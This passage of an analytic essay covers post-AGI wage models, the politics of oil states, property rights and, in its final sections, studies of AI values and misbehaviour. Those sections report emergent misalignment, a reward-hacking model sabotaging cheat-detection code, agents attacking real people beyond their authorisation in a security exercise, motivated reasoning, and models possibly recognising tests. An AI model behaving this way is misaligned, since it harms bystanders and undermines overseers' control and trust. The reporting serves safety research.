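Korinek and Suh also simulate how wages change over time when people can save and build more machines. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. With the starting values they use, wages end up at a little over a third of their initial level. An American on $60,000 a year would drop to about $21,000, which is enough to survive on at today's prices, but someone in a poor country who lives on $3 a day would drop to about $1, which may not be enough. Wages then stay at that level while the economy grows by 18% a year, unless AI also speeds up research and raises general productivity.

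Workers lose so much while the economy booms because they need tools, and tools become more expensive to use once their owners can earn money from them without workers. In the same simulation, the return on a unit of capital roughly triples.

The collapse depends on a limit to how complex human tasks can get. If there are always harder tasks that only people can do, and machines take them over slowly enough for investment to keep up, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh also consider a burst of automation followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. In that case, wages collapse and then start to recover in about the ninth year as capital accumulates, but a family without savings would struggle in the meantime.

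Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything.

### Why total wages might not fall

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, is more optimistic about wages. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that computing power grows without limit and that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In his model, computers eventually take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and moving goods. People may keep some other work, such as hospitality and live performance, because computers are more useful elsewhere.

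A person's wage then can't exceed

*p* × *c*

where *c* is the computing power needed to reproduce the most demanding work they can do, and *p* is what a unit of computing power adds to output. This is the $2 machine again, but Restrepo's ceiling stops falling. If better software halves the computing needed for every task, each unit of computing power also produces twice as much, so the ceiling stays where it is. People who keep jobs that nobody bothers to automate earn less than the ceiling, since otherwise it would be worth automating them.

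Labour's share of income still falls towards zero. By the higher estimates Restrepo cites, a human brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform roughly 10²⁸. Computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴, so almost all income would go to whoever owned the computers.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers' total pay would be at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. In an efficient market, moving them can't increase total output, so they must already earn at least that much.

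This is a good argument if the people in the zone need only their own skill. But workers also need tractors, electricity and fields, and would have to outbid companies running AI for them. That is why Korinek and Suh can find that wages collapse while Restrepo finds that they rise. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other inputs are scarce, but he thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise, so a farmer who owns her fields might be better off, though a tenant might not.

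The argument also covers only the total. Some workers could lose heavily while others gained, particularly if the timing of automation depends on new software rather than on the supply of computers. A surgeon whose hardest operation is the last thing machines can't do earns a large premium for it. As soon as software can do it too, her pay drops to the cost of the computing that replaces her.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows how average pay could hide such losses. It treats AI as a third input alongside human labour and capital. This "artificial labour" works like a person, but investors can multiply it like a machine. Adding more raises people's total pay if AI is a poor substitute for them and lowers their total pay if AI is a good one. Near full automation, total pay can shrink because jobs disappear, even as the remaining jobs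 pay more. For example, if 1,000 people earn $100,000 each and automation leaves 100 jobs paying $200,000, average pay among those still working doubles but total pay falls by 80%.

Edhan and Hellman also point out that automation needs investment, some of which comes from workers' savings. If wages fell too early, there could be too little money for further automation. Once the owners of machines save enough to pay for it themselves, falling wages no longer limit automation in this way.

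*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) treats skilled and less skilled workers separately and finds that household consumption can rise or fall. In the pessimistic case, automation removes about 80% of less skilled workers' paid work, makes it harder for them to acquire skills, and makes existing equipment obsolete. A few owners receive most of the gains, and consumption falls. With larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and wider ownership, consumption rises. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two cases. Several of the key numbers are assumptions, so the paper mainly shows how much the result depends on them.

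### When land runs short

Matthew Barnett makes the best-known argument that wages could fall below subsistence, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He adds land to the production function:

*Y* = *A* *L*^*a* *K*^*b* *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

*W* is land, or anything else essential that investment can't increase. *L* now includes AI workers as well as people, because Barnett assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of income that go to labour, capital and land.

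If the numbers of workers and machines both grow *n*-fold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by *n*^(−*c*), where *c* is land's share of income. If that share is 5%, about what Trammell and Patel give for natural resources, a thousandfold increase in workers and machines would lower wages by only 29%. A 41% rise in productivity would make up for that.

But this is the wage measured in goods generally. Measured in land, it falls much further. The formula implies that

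wage / rent = (*a*/*c*) × (*W*/*L*)

so if there are a thousand times as many workers, an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land. If renting the land that grows a worker's food now takes 1% of their wage, it would then take ten times their whole wage. General productivity, *A*, doesn't appear in this ratio because it raises rents as much as wages. The worker would be safe only if people learned to grow food on far less land, or if most of the AI workers were in deserts or in space and used land that nobody farms.

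Without AI, there is a limit to how far wages can fall. When they drop below subsistence, people die or have fewer children, workers become scarcer, and wages recover. AI workers would remove this limit because they need electricity rather than food. A human body uses about 100 watts, and running a machine on the same power costs around 25 cents a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If such a machine could do a person's job, competition could eventually push pay for that job towards the cost of the machine's electricity and hardware.

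Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for a while, possibly for many years after companies adopt AGI widely. He doesn't think it can do so forever, because productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

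The argument from physical limits supports a fall in wages in the very long run, but gives little reason to expect one within 20 years. For wages to fall that soon, AI workers would have to multiply much faster than the factories, railways and power lines they need, which Barnett considers possible. Korinek and Suh offer some support for an earlier fall, because when they add a scarce resource that takes a tenth of income to their model, wages peak after about ten years even if automation continues at its traditional pace.

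Barnett predicts low wages, not mass starvation. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people vastly better off, because they also have other income, such as returns on investments. That argument depends on who owns capital and who receives transfers, so it doesn't contradict the prediction about wages.

### What happened to working horses

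Something like this has already happened to horses. The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and more than 20 million in 1900. Railways spread during those years and made horses more useful, because goods still had to be hauled to and from the stations. The number peaked at about 26 million around 1915. Then lorries and tractors took over the remaining work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

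This resembles the rise and collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. It also supports Barnett's point about land, since growing feed for these animals took some 90 million acres at the peak, roughly three and a half acres each. Comparative advantage meant that a farmer could always have found something useful for a horse to do, but it didn't guarantee that the work would be worth the cost of feeding the horse, and eventually it wasn't.

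The comparison with horses is less useful as a guide to how people would live. Horses were never paid for their work, and their numbers fell because their owners bred fewer of them and sent many to slaughter. They couldn't own property, vote for a tax on tractors or refuse to leave the farm. A person who owned land could live off it or rent it out, even if no one would pay for their work.

People could also learn new trades, which horses mostly couldn't, but that would help much less if AI learned each new trade faster. Property and votes are more important differences between people and horses, but they help only people who have them and can keep them.

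### What the labour market looked like in 2026

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for early signs of AI's effects in American payroll records (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026). The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month and run to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

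The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group of occupations it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

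Employers mostly did this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as an aid. Little of the adjustment came through base pay. So far companies seem to respond by leaving posts empty, whereas the example of the $2 machine would lead one to expect falling wages.

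Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves the gap to 9 points, which could plausibly be due to chance. However, this adjustment might hide a real effect, because AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people acquire at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

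*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. So even if employers aren't cutting the pay for a given job, graduates who can't get the better-paid jobs still earn less.

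The Burning Glass Institute's November 2026 report, which Irwin and Brown (2026) covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. Here too, the gap comes from people companies never hired. The institute names AI as a possible cause, but it calculated the gap by assuming that the old trend would otherwise have continued. Higher interest rates or excessive hiring during the pandemic could also have ended that trend.

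Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that, since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible.

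These studies compare jobs that AI affects a lot with jobs that it affects less. That comparison can show which workers AI affects first and whether it is replacing or helping them, but not what would happen under full automation, when workers couldn't move to jobs that AI affects less.

Healthy average wages wouldn't be much reassurance that a wage collapse isn't coming, because in Korinek and Suh's example wages are still rising when machines do four fifths of all tasks. Weak hiring of young people doesn't prove that a collapse is coming either, since it would also occur if AI took over routine junior work and then stopped improving.

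Pay in occupations where AI can already do the entire job would be better evidence. If people in those occupations still earn many times what the AI costs, customers or employers must value something the AI doesn't provide. If their pay falls towards the cost of the AI, the example of the $2 machine will have been a good guide to wages.

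## Whether people without bargaining power keep their income and rights

If wages no longer cover what people need, they have to live on property or on transfers such as pensions. Both depend on law. Shares have value because courts enforce the owner's claim, and governments pay pensions because parliaments voted for them. Drago and Laine expect governments to neglect people they no longer need, largely based on the example of countries that depend on oil. Decades of political science research on those countries support only part of the comparison.

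### What oil income does to democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state from 0 to 10 on democracy and tested whether its oil exports predicted its score five years later, controlling for its earlier score, average income, Muslim share of the population and OECD membership. Each extra percentage point of GDP that came from oil exports lowered the score by about 0.035 points. For Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports were worth about 45% of GDP, Ross estimates a loss of 1.5 points.

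Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. Drago and Laine would expect this, because farming employs many people and most of the income goes to private growers. Oil also did more harm in poor countries. By Ross's estimates, a find worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. When he compared countries only with their own past, however, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, so something else about oil-rich countries might have kept them undemocratic.

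In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher. Nineteen tended to be more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. As late as 1949, only four countries produced much oil, and in poorer countries foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic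 at about the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Many oil states did become more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo had found, but other countries changed much more.

So oil seems to have helped dictators once they received the money themselves, but the effect is modest. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil income explains about 3% of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after 1984.

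The effect also seems largely confined to countries that were already authoritarian. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that windfalls don't affect a democracy's political system. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found signs of a curse in 100 developing countries when they didn't control for earlier institutions that promote democracy, which suggests that those institutions explain part of the pattern. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports no consensus on whether the curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule.

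Dictators may lose the advantage oil gives them when production declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of nine percentage points relative to the general trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive. Income from AI might never decline, so people who lost their political say might not get a chance to regain it.

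These studies are fairly reassuring for people who already live in democracies. But they can't test what would happen if nobody needed human work, because oil-rich democracies still had workers who paid taxes and could strike. They also measure elections and freedoms, not whether people could afford food.

### Who received the money

Norway, Alaska and the Gulf monarchies all passed some of their oil income on to ordinary people. Norway found its oil in 1969, more than half a century after it gave all adults the vote. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and saves the revenue in a national fund. The government aims to spend only about 3% of the fund a year. This money helps pay for schools, hospitals and pensions, but Norwegians don't get a cheque from the fund.

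Since 1982, Alaska has paid an annual dividend from its oil fund to almost everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children but not people in prison for a serious crime. In 2016, with the state short of money, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, reducing it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The payment was long established and popular with voters, but the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the veto was legal, because residents have no right to the money until the legislature approves it in the annual budget.

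Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have received government jobs, free healthcare and cheap energy, but can't vote their rulers out. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. Many citizens, like the woman in the comfortable flat, live well but have little political say.

Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, whose right to stay usually depends on their job. Even citizenship isn't always secure. Since 2024, Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis.

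These governments chose who would benefit mainly by citizenship or residence. That approach would do little for people in countries without leading AI companies. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that the more successful AI is in the countries that build it, the more it could disrupt countries that don't.

### Votes won under threat of revolt

Norwegians could claim a share of the oil partly because they could already vote. In a 2000 paper and a later book, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that European elites feared revolution and couldn't prevent it with promises alone, so they extended the vote to people who would use it to tax them.

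People can seriously threaten a revolution only occasionally, perhaps after a bad harvest or a lost war. The rich can promise to share their wealth, but they have no reason to keep paying once the threat passes. If a revolt is possible one year in ten, and the rich hand over 10% of their income only in that year, they give up an average of just 1% a year, so people might prefer to revolt. The vote is a more believable offer because people can use it to demand a share in the other nine years too.

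Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which increased the electorate from roughly 490,000 to 800,000, is one of the main examples for the theory that elites extend the vote to prevent revolution. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform to make revolution unnecessary. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that English constituencies close to the farm riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect reformers. The theory explains working men's votes better than women's, since women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without threatening revolution.

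The vote is safer than a promise because taking it away usually requires a coup. But if AI made revolt hopeless and a coup easy, then under Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the elite would have no reason to leave the vote in place. People would then keep it only if their rulers respected democracy for its own sake.

The essay *Let them eat Nvidia chips* (2026) argues that unless AI takes over the economy suddenly, governments will have to redistribute income during the transition. This is plausible while people can still strike and revolt. Noema's *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It* likewise expects that the more concentrated wealth becomes, the more extreme the remedy will be. But concessions won while people can still strike and revolt could disappear later, like the elite's promises in the theory, unless people make them very hard to reverse.

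### Support for people who do little paid work

Trammell and Ho see no reason rich countries couldn't keep supporting people who do little paid work. These countries spend roughly 8% of national income on public pensions, in addition to what they spend on disability benefits. Whether the support would last depends on why people provide it now.

Votes seem to matter a great deal. In Britain in 2025, the full state pension was about £230 a week. Asylum seekers, who generally can't vote and mostly aren't allowed to work, got about £49 a week and a place to live. Part of the difference is that pensioners paid contributions while they worked. People abroad generally can't vote in rich countries and haven't paid contributions there, and those countries spend about 0.3% of their national income on foreign aid. This aid is also easy to cut, as the United States showed in 2025 when it closed its main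 aid agency.

But votes can only be part of the explanation. People with severe intellectual disabilities seldom vote and may never have had a job, yet their care often costs far more than a pension. Their parents and siblings vote, and anyone might have a disabled child or become disabled. Many people with no such personal interest also think abandoning them would be wrong.

Family ties and moral conviction have sometimes failed to protect people when elections no longer did. From 1939, Nazi Germany murdered disabled people, whom its propaganda portrayed as a burden. By August 1941 it had killed about 70,000 in gas chambers. Relatives and clergy protested, and Hitler ordered the gassing stopped, perhaps because he wanted to keep public support during the war, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. The protesters had some influence over a regime that still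 needed soldiers and workers. A ruler with an army of machines might not need to listen to such protests.

AI would not stop people from loving their relatives, but family ties protect only people whose relatives have something to give. If a few thousand families owned nearly everything, most people would not be related to any of them. Workers also support disability benefits partly because they might need them one day, a reason that would not apply to the owner of a vast AI fortune.

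Moral conviction could protect far more people, and in a much richer economy even weak convictions would provide a lot of support. If the American economy grew a hundredfold and those in charge gave other Americans 0.3% of it, the share that rich countries now give in aid, each person would receive about $25,000 a year. That could be a decent income if land and energy stayed affordable. But the recipients would depend on a few people's convictions and have no way to object if those people changed their minds.

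### Whether owners would keep their property

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (June 2026), Fernando Borretti argues that owning shares in AI companies won't protect anyone, including billionaires. Members of the public who would rather not rely on generosity can now own part of a leading AI company, because Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as *The Superintelligence Racket* in In These Times reported.

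Borretti assumes that AI can do all cognitive and physical work better and more cheaply than people. Machines then run the economy, the state enforces property rights, and a small group of owners sits between them. He writes that the old aristocracy at least supplied army officers, but these owners would be no use as managers, soldiers or officials. The state can give its orders directly to the AI.

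He then imagines a war in which the state wants the owners' factories. The owners sue, but they have no army, and the public already resents them. The state arrests them and changes the names in the share register. The next day, the AI running a missile company keeps building missiles under a new board of generals and politicians.

Borretti argues that a state would lose nothing by seizing an aligned AI. The usual objection is that states that respect property become richer than states that seize it. Borretti replies that this is true because people work and invest less if they expect the state to take what they earn, whereas an aligned AI would work just as hard for its new owner.

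The oil nationalisations of the 1970s give this argument some support. Nearly all oil-exporting developing countries seized foreign companies' assets and kept selling oil. Great wealth doesn't always buy political protection. In 2003, Russian agents arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and most of his oil company ended up under state control.

Courts have sometimes stopped governments from doing what Borretti describes. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he returned the mills. The court had no troops to enforce its ruling, but Truman respected its authority and depended on voters and officials who did too. Borretti's argument is much stronger for a government that no longer depends on voters or officials.

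The best case for property rights surviving starts from rulers' interest in protecting their own property. A general who helps seize a company weakens the rules that protect his own house and savings, and has to trust his colleagues to divide the spoils fairly. Governments that compete for investment also have reason to reassure owners, as long as owners can build their next data centre elsewhere. And AI systems trained to obey the law might refuse to carry out an illegal seizure. Developers could make an aligned AI follow court rulings, although Borretti assumes it would do whatever the state tells it.

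An economy run by AI would probably still need prices and some form of ownership. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that even abundant resources are finite, and that prices help many separate buyers and sellers decide how to use them.

This is a good reason to expect property rights to survive, but a weaker reason to expect ordinary people to keep their property. Settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Similarly, powerful humans or AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's.

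Owners could also keep their property and still lose their position, as the English aristocrats did in Duvenaud's example. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) attributes the industrialists' rise to factories, a new kind of capital that earned much more than land. One reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another replied that people notice only the families that survived. In either case, a family could stay comfortable and still lose most of its influence.

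Borretti expects the officials to eventually lose power too, because states that leave decisions to faster AI systems would win wars against states that don't. This is the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe, applied to governments. People wouldn't necessarily be poor before then. In his scenario, the state taxes the machine economy and pays them enough for food and rent. If the state had seized the AI companies, it would have even more to give them, but no private owner would be left with the resources to oppose it.

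### Who has property to fall back on

Even if property rights hold, most people own too little to live on. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) reports that about 3% of Americans are in the top tenth for income from both work and capital. That share has risen steadily since the early 1980s, while children's chances of out-earning their parents have fallen. In Mexico, where well-paid doctors and lawyers seldom own much capital, the share is below 1%.

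Members of this group receive about $20,500 a year each from capital alone, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. Because they have both salaries and investments, a bad year on the stock market or the loss of a job hurts them less. About 60% of American households have negligible income from capital, according to Milanović and Gilman. In Spain the figure is 79% and in Peru 96%.

Milanović and Gilman expect AI to transform the relationship between capital and labour on which this group depends. If its members lost their salaries, most could still live on their investments, though less well. People who hoped to join them would have a bigger problem, because those who don't inherit capital usually build it up by saving from a good salary. Losing that route would help produce the fixed social hierarchy that Drago and Laine foresee, with nearly everyone outside the owning families dependent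 on transfers.

This could also make property less secure. Many of the professionals who now write, interpret and enforce the law own shares, as do millions of voters through their pension funds. If ownership became far more concentrated, fewer people would have a reason to defend it.

### Evidence to look for in the next few years

How governments treat young people who can't find a first job would be an early test of the prediction that they will neglect people without bargaining power. These young people have little work to withhold, have paid little into social insurance and vote less than pensioners. Extending benefits to them as AI reduced hiring would be evidence against the prediction. It would be evidence for the prediction if governments cut those benefits while their revenue from AI companies was rising, especially if pensioners kept theirs.

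The Gulf states might provide a harsher test. If machines replaced their foreign workers, rulers would have to decide what to do with residents who had neither a job nor a vote. Sending them home would fit the view that states support only the people they need or consider their own. Letting them stay and giving them an income would be good evidence that moral conviction can protect people without bargaining power.

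The best test of whether property is safe would be an emergency in which a government took control of a leading AI company. Borretti would look right if the government paid the owners little or nothing, ran the systems without them and ignored the courts. Property would look safer if the government paid a fair price, or obeyed a court ruling to return the company, as Truman did with the steel mills. That would be only limited reassurance, because the government would probably still need human soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

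## Whether AI systems will care about people at all

Courts and parliaments can protect people only while those in power respect their decisions. If AI systems held power, people's lives could depend on whether those systems cared at all about human welfare. Greenblatt thinks even slight concern would usually be enough for people to survive, while Soares thinks developers would find it very hard to instil even that much.

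Some researchers expect AI systems trained on human writing to absorb some of the concern for others that people express in it. Others expect this concern to disappear as training selects for whatever achieves goals best.

### The argument for a ruthless superintelligence

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) defends the second expectation in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He observes that an AI able to found companies or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something has to explain how it finds the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

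One way an AI can gain abilities is by imitating what a skilled person would do. Language models begin by learning to predict text, most of it written by people, and Byrnes thinks they get nearly all their abilities this way. He doesn't expect imitation to make them ruthless, because most people aren't.

The other explanation is what Byrnes calls consequentialism, in which an AI has a goal for the future and searches for actions that will achieve it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for getting results, produces systems of this kind. Byrnes argues that they are ruthless by default because they will take any action that scores well. A system rewarded for making people happy may learn to drug them by force, and one punished for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught. People also pursue goals, but evolution gave them social instincts, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to give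 an AI an equivalent.

Byrnes thinks a superintelligence would have to be a consequentialist, because imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for thousands of years. To build new sciences as humanity did, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks only selection by results would work for that long, and that it would gradually dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

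One reader replied that people invent things by pursuing goals but also have social instincts, so a good enough imitator might copy both. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between. The reader wasn't very optimistic either, and thought developers would probably make their models ruthless by accident.

Byrnes's view of what language models can't do looks weaker than it did in February 2026, because they now do original research in mathematics. If they do it by imitation, then imitation can produce more capable systems than he thought. If they do it because of reinforcement learning, then by his argument they should be getting more ruthless, and researchers can look for signs of that.

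### How language models value lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. From these choices, they calculated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. For lives in a given country, they used the formula

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* can differ between countries. If *a* is the same for two countries, one life in the first is worth *e*^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*) lives in the second. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

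These preferences are disturbing, but they look more like bias than indifference, since GPT-4o placed some value even on the lives it valued least. The shape of the formula may matter more for human survival. Each tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same amount of utility, so going from one person to 8,000 adds 39% as much as going from one person to eight billion. A superintelligence with preferences like these might be fairly satisfied if only a tiny fraction of humanity survived. This applies the formula far beyond its original purpose, but it shows that an AI could value human life and still see little reason to save most people.

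Some models also have stronger biases than people do. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared models' and people's choices about whom to save. GPT-4o Mini favoured women, the young and people of high status much more strongly than the human participants did.

Later studies suggest that such preferences are less stable than they first appeared. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected 1.2 million choices that five models made while writing texts such as news articles, school essays and Reddit posts. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed much the same, but exchange rates, such as those between lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one.

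Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' preferences were more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making outcomes better or worse in small steps. If a model would rather fund a treatment that eases patients' pain than build a library, it should also prefer a treatment that ends their pain. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ranging from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time, or 59% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, passing 54% of the time without reasoning and 74% with it. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, but the results give little support to the idea that models' values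 become coherent simply because the models get bigger.

All these studies ask models about imaginary outcomes, and the answers may be weak evidence of how the models act. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose, and found that their preferences were similar. But a model's choice of tasks doesn't show whether it would accept failing one to protect someone.

### How little training it takes to make a model hostile

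In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known example of emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class.

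Researchers at Anthropic found something similar later that year, after letting a model learn to cheat on programming tasks through reinforcement learning. The model began to misbehave in other ways, and in 12% of one set of tests it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this other misbehavior, although the model continued to cheat.

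These findings partly support Byrnes, because rewarding a model for results made it more hostile. But he would expect a ruthless system to do whatever scored well, with or without permission. Permission made a large difference here, probably because the models had learned from human writing what kind of character cheats or hides flaws, and began to act like one.

The same sensitivity can work in people's favour. OpenAI researchers found that training a hostile model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely removed the hostility. A model's concern for people therefore seems as easy to repair as to damage, but this is reassuring only while people still control the training.

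### What models do when a person is in the way

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, accidentally gathered evidence of how models treat real people. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, with internet access on and some safeguards off. In ten of those runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 model did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. No harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

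Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They added up to 16 statements to this summary, suggesting or saying outright that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added instructions not to attack, it continued in only three of 25.

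An explicit prohibition had a large effect on Mythos 5, while evidence that its victim was real had none. This looks more like following rules than caring about the person. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, so ignorance doesn't explain its behavior. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they gave that answer, although for three of them this gap between answers and actions mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real.

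Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often gave bad reasons for believing that the developer was simulated, but they found no cases where it gave clearly bad reasons for the opposite conclusion. They suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish the task, but they didn't know enough about Mythos 5's training to test this.

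They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and examined why the models held back when they didn't attack:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic's Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
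| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

Anthropic's models attacked much less after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's attacked more with each new version. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

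Serious incidents of this kind seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, that found four cases of Claude models breaking into real systems and nothing else as serious. Anthropic already knew about all four. Anthropic attributes the behaviour partly to "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

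A superintelligence could kill people through recklessness as well as hostility. It might wreck the climate while building factories, as Christiano fears, and still be able to explain accurately what it was doing to people.

### Why a superintelligence might behave differently

The newer Anthropic models may have behaved better partly because they suspected their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer models suspected it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising tests.

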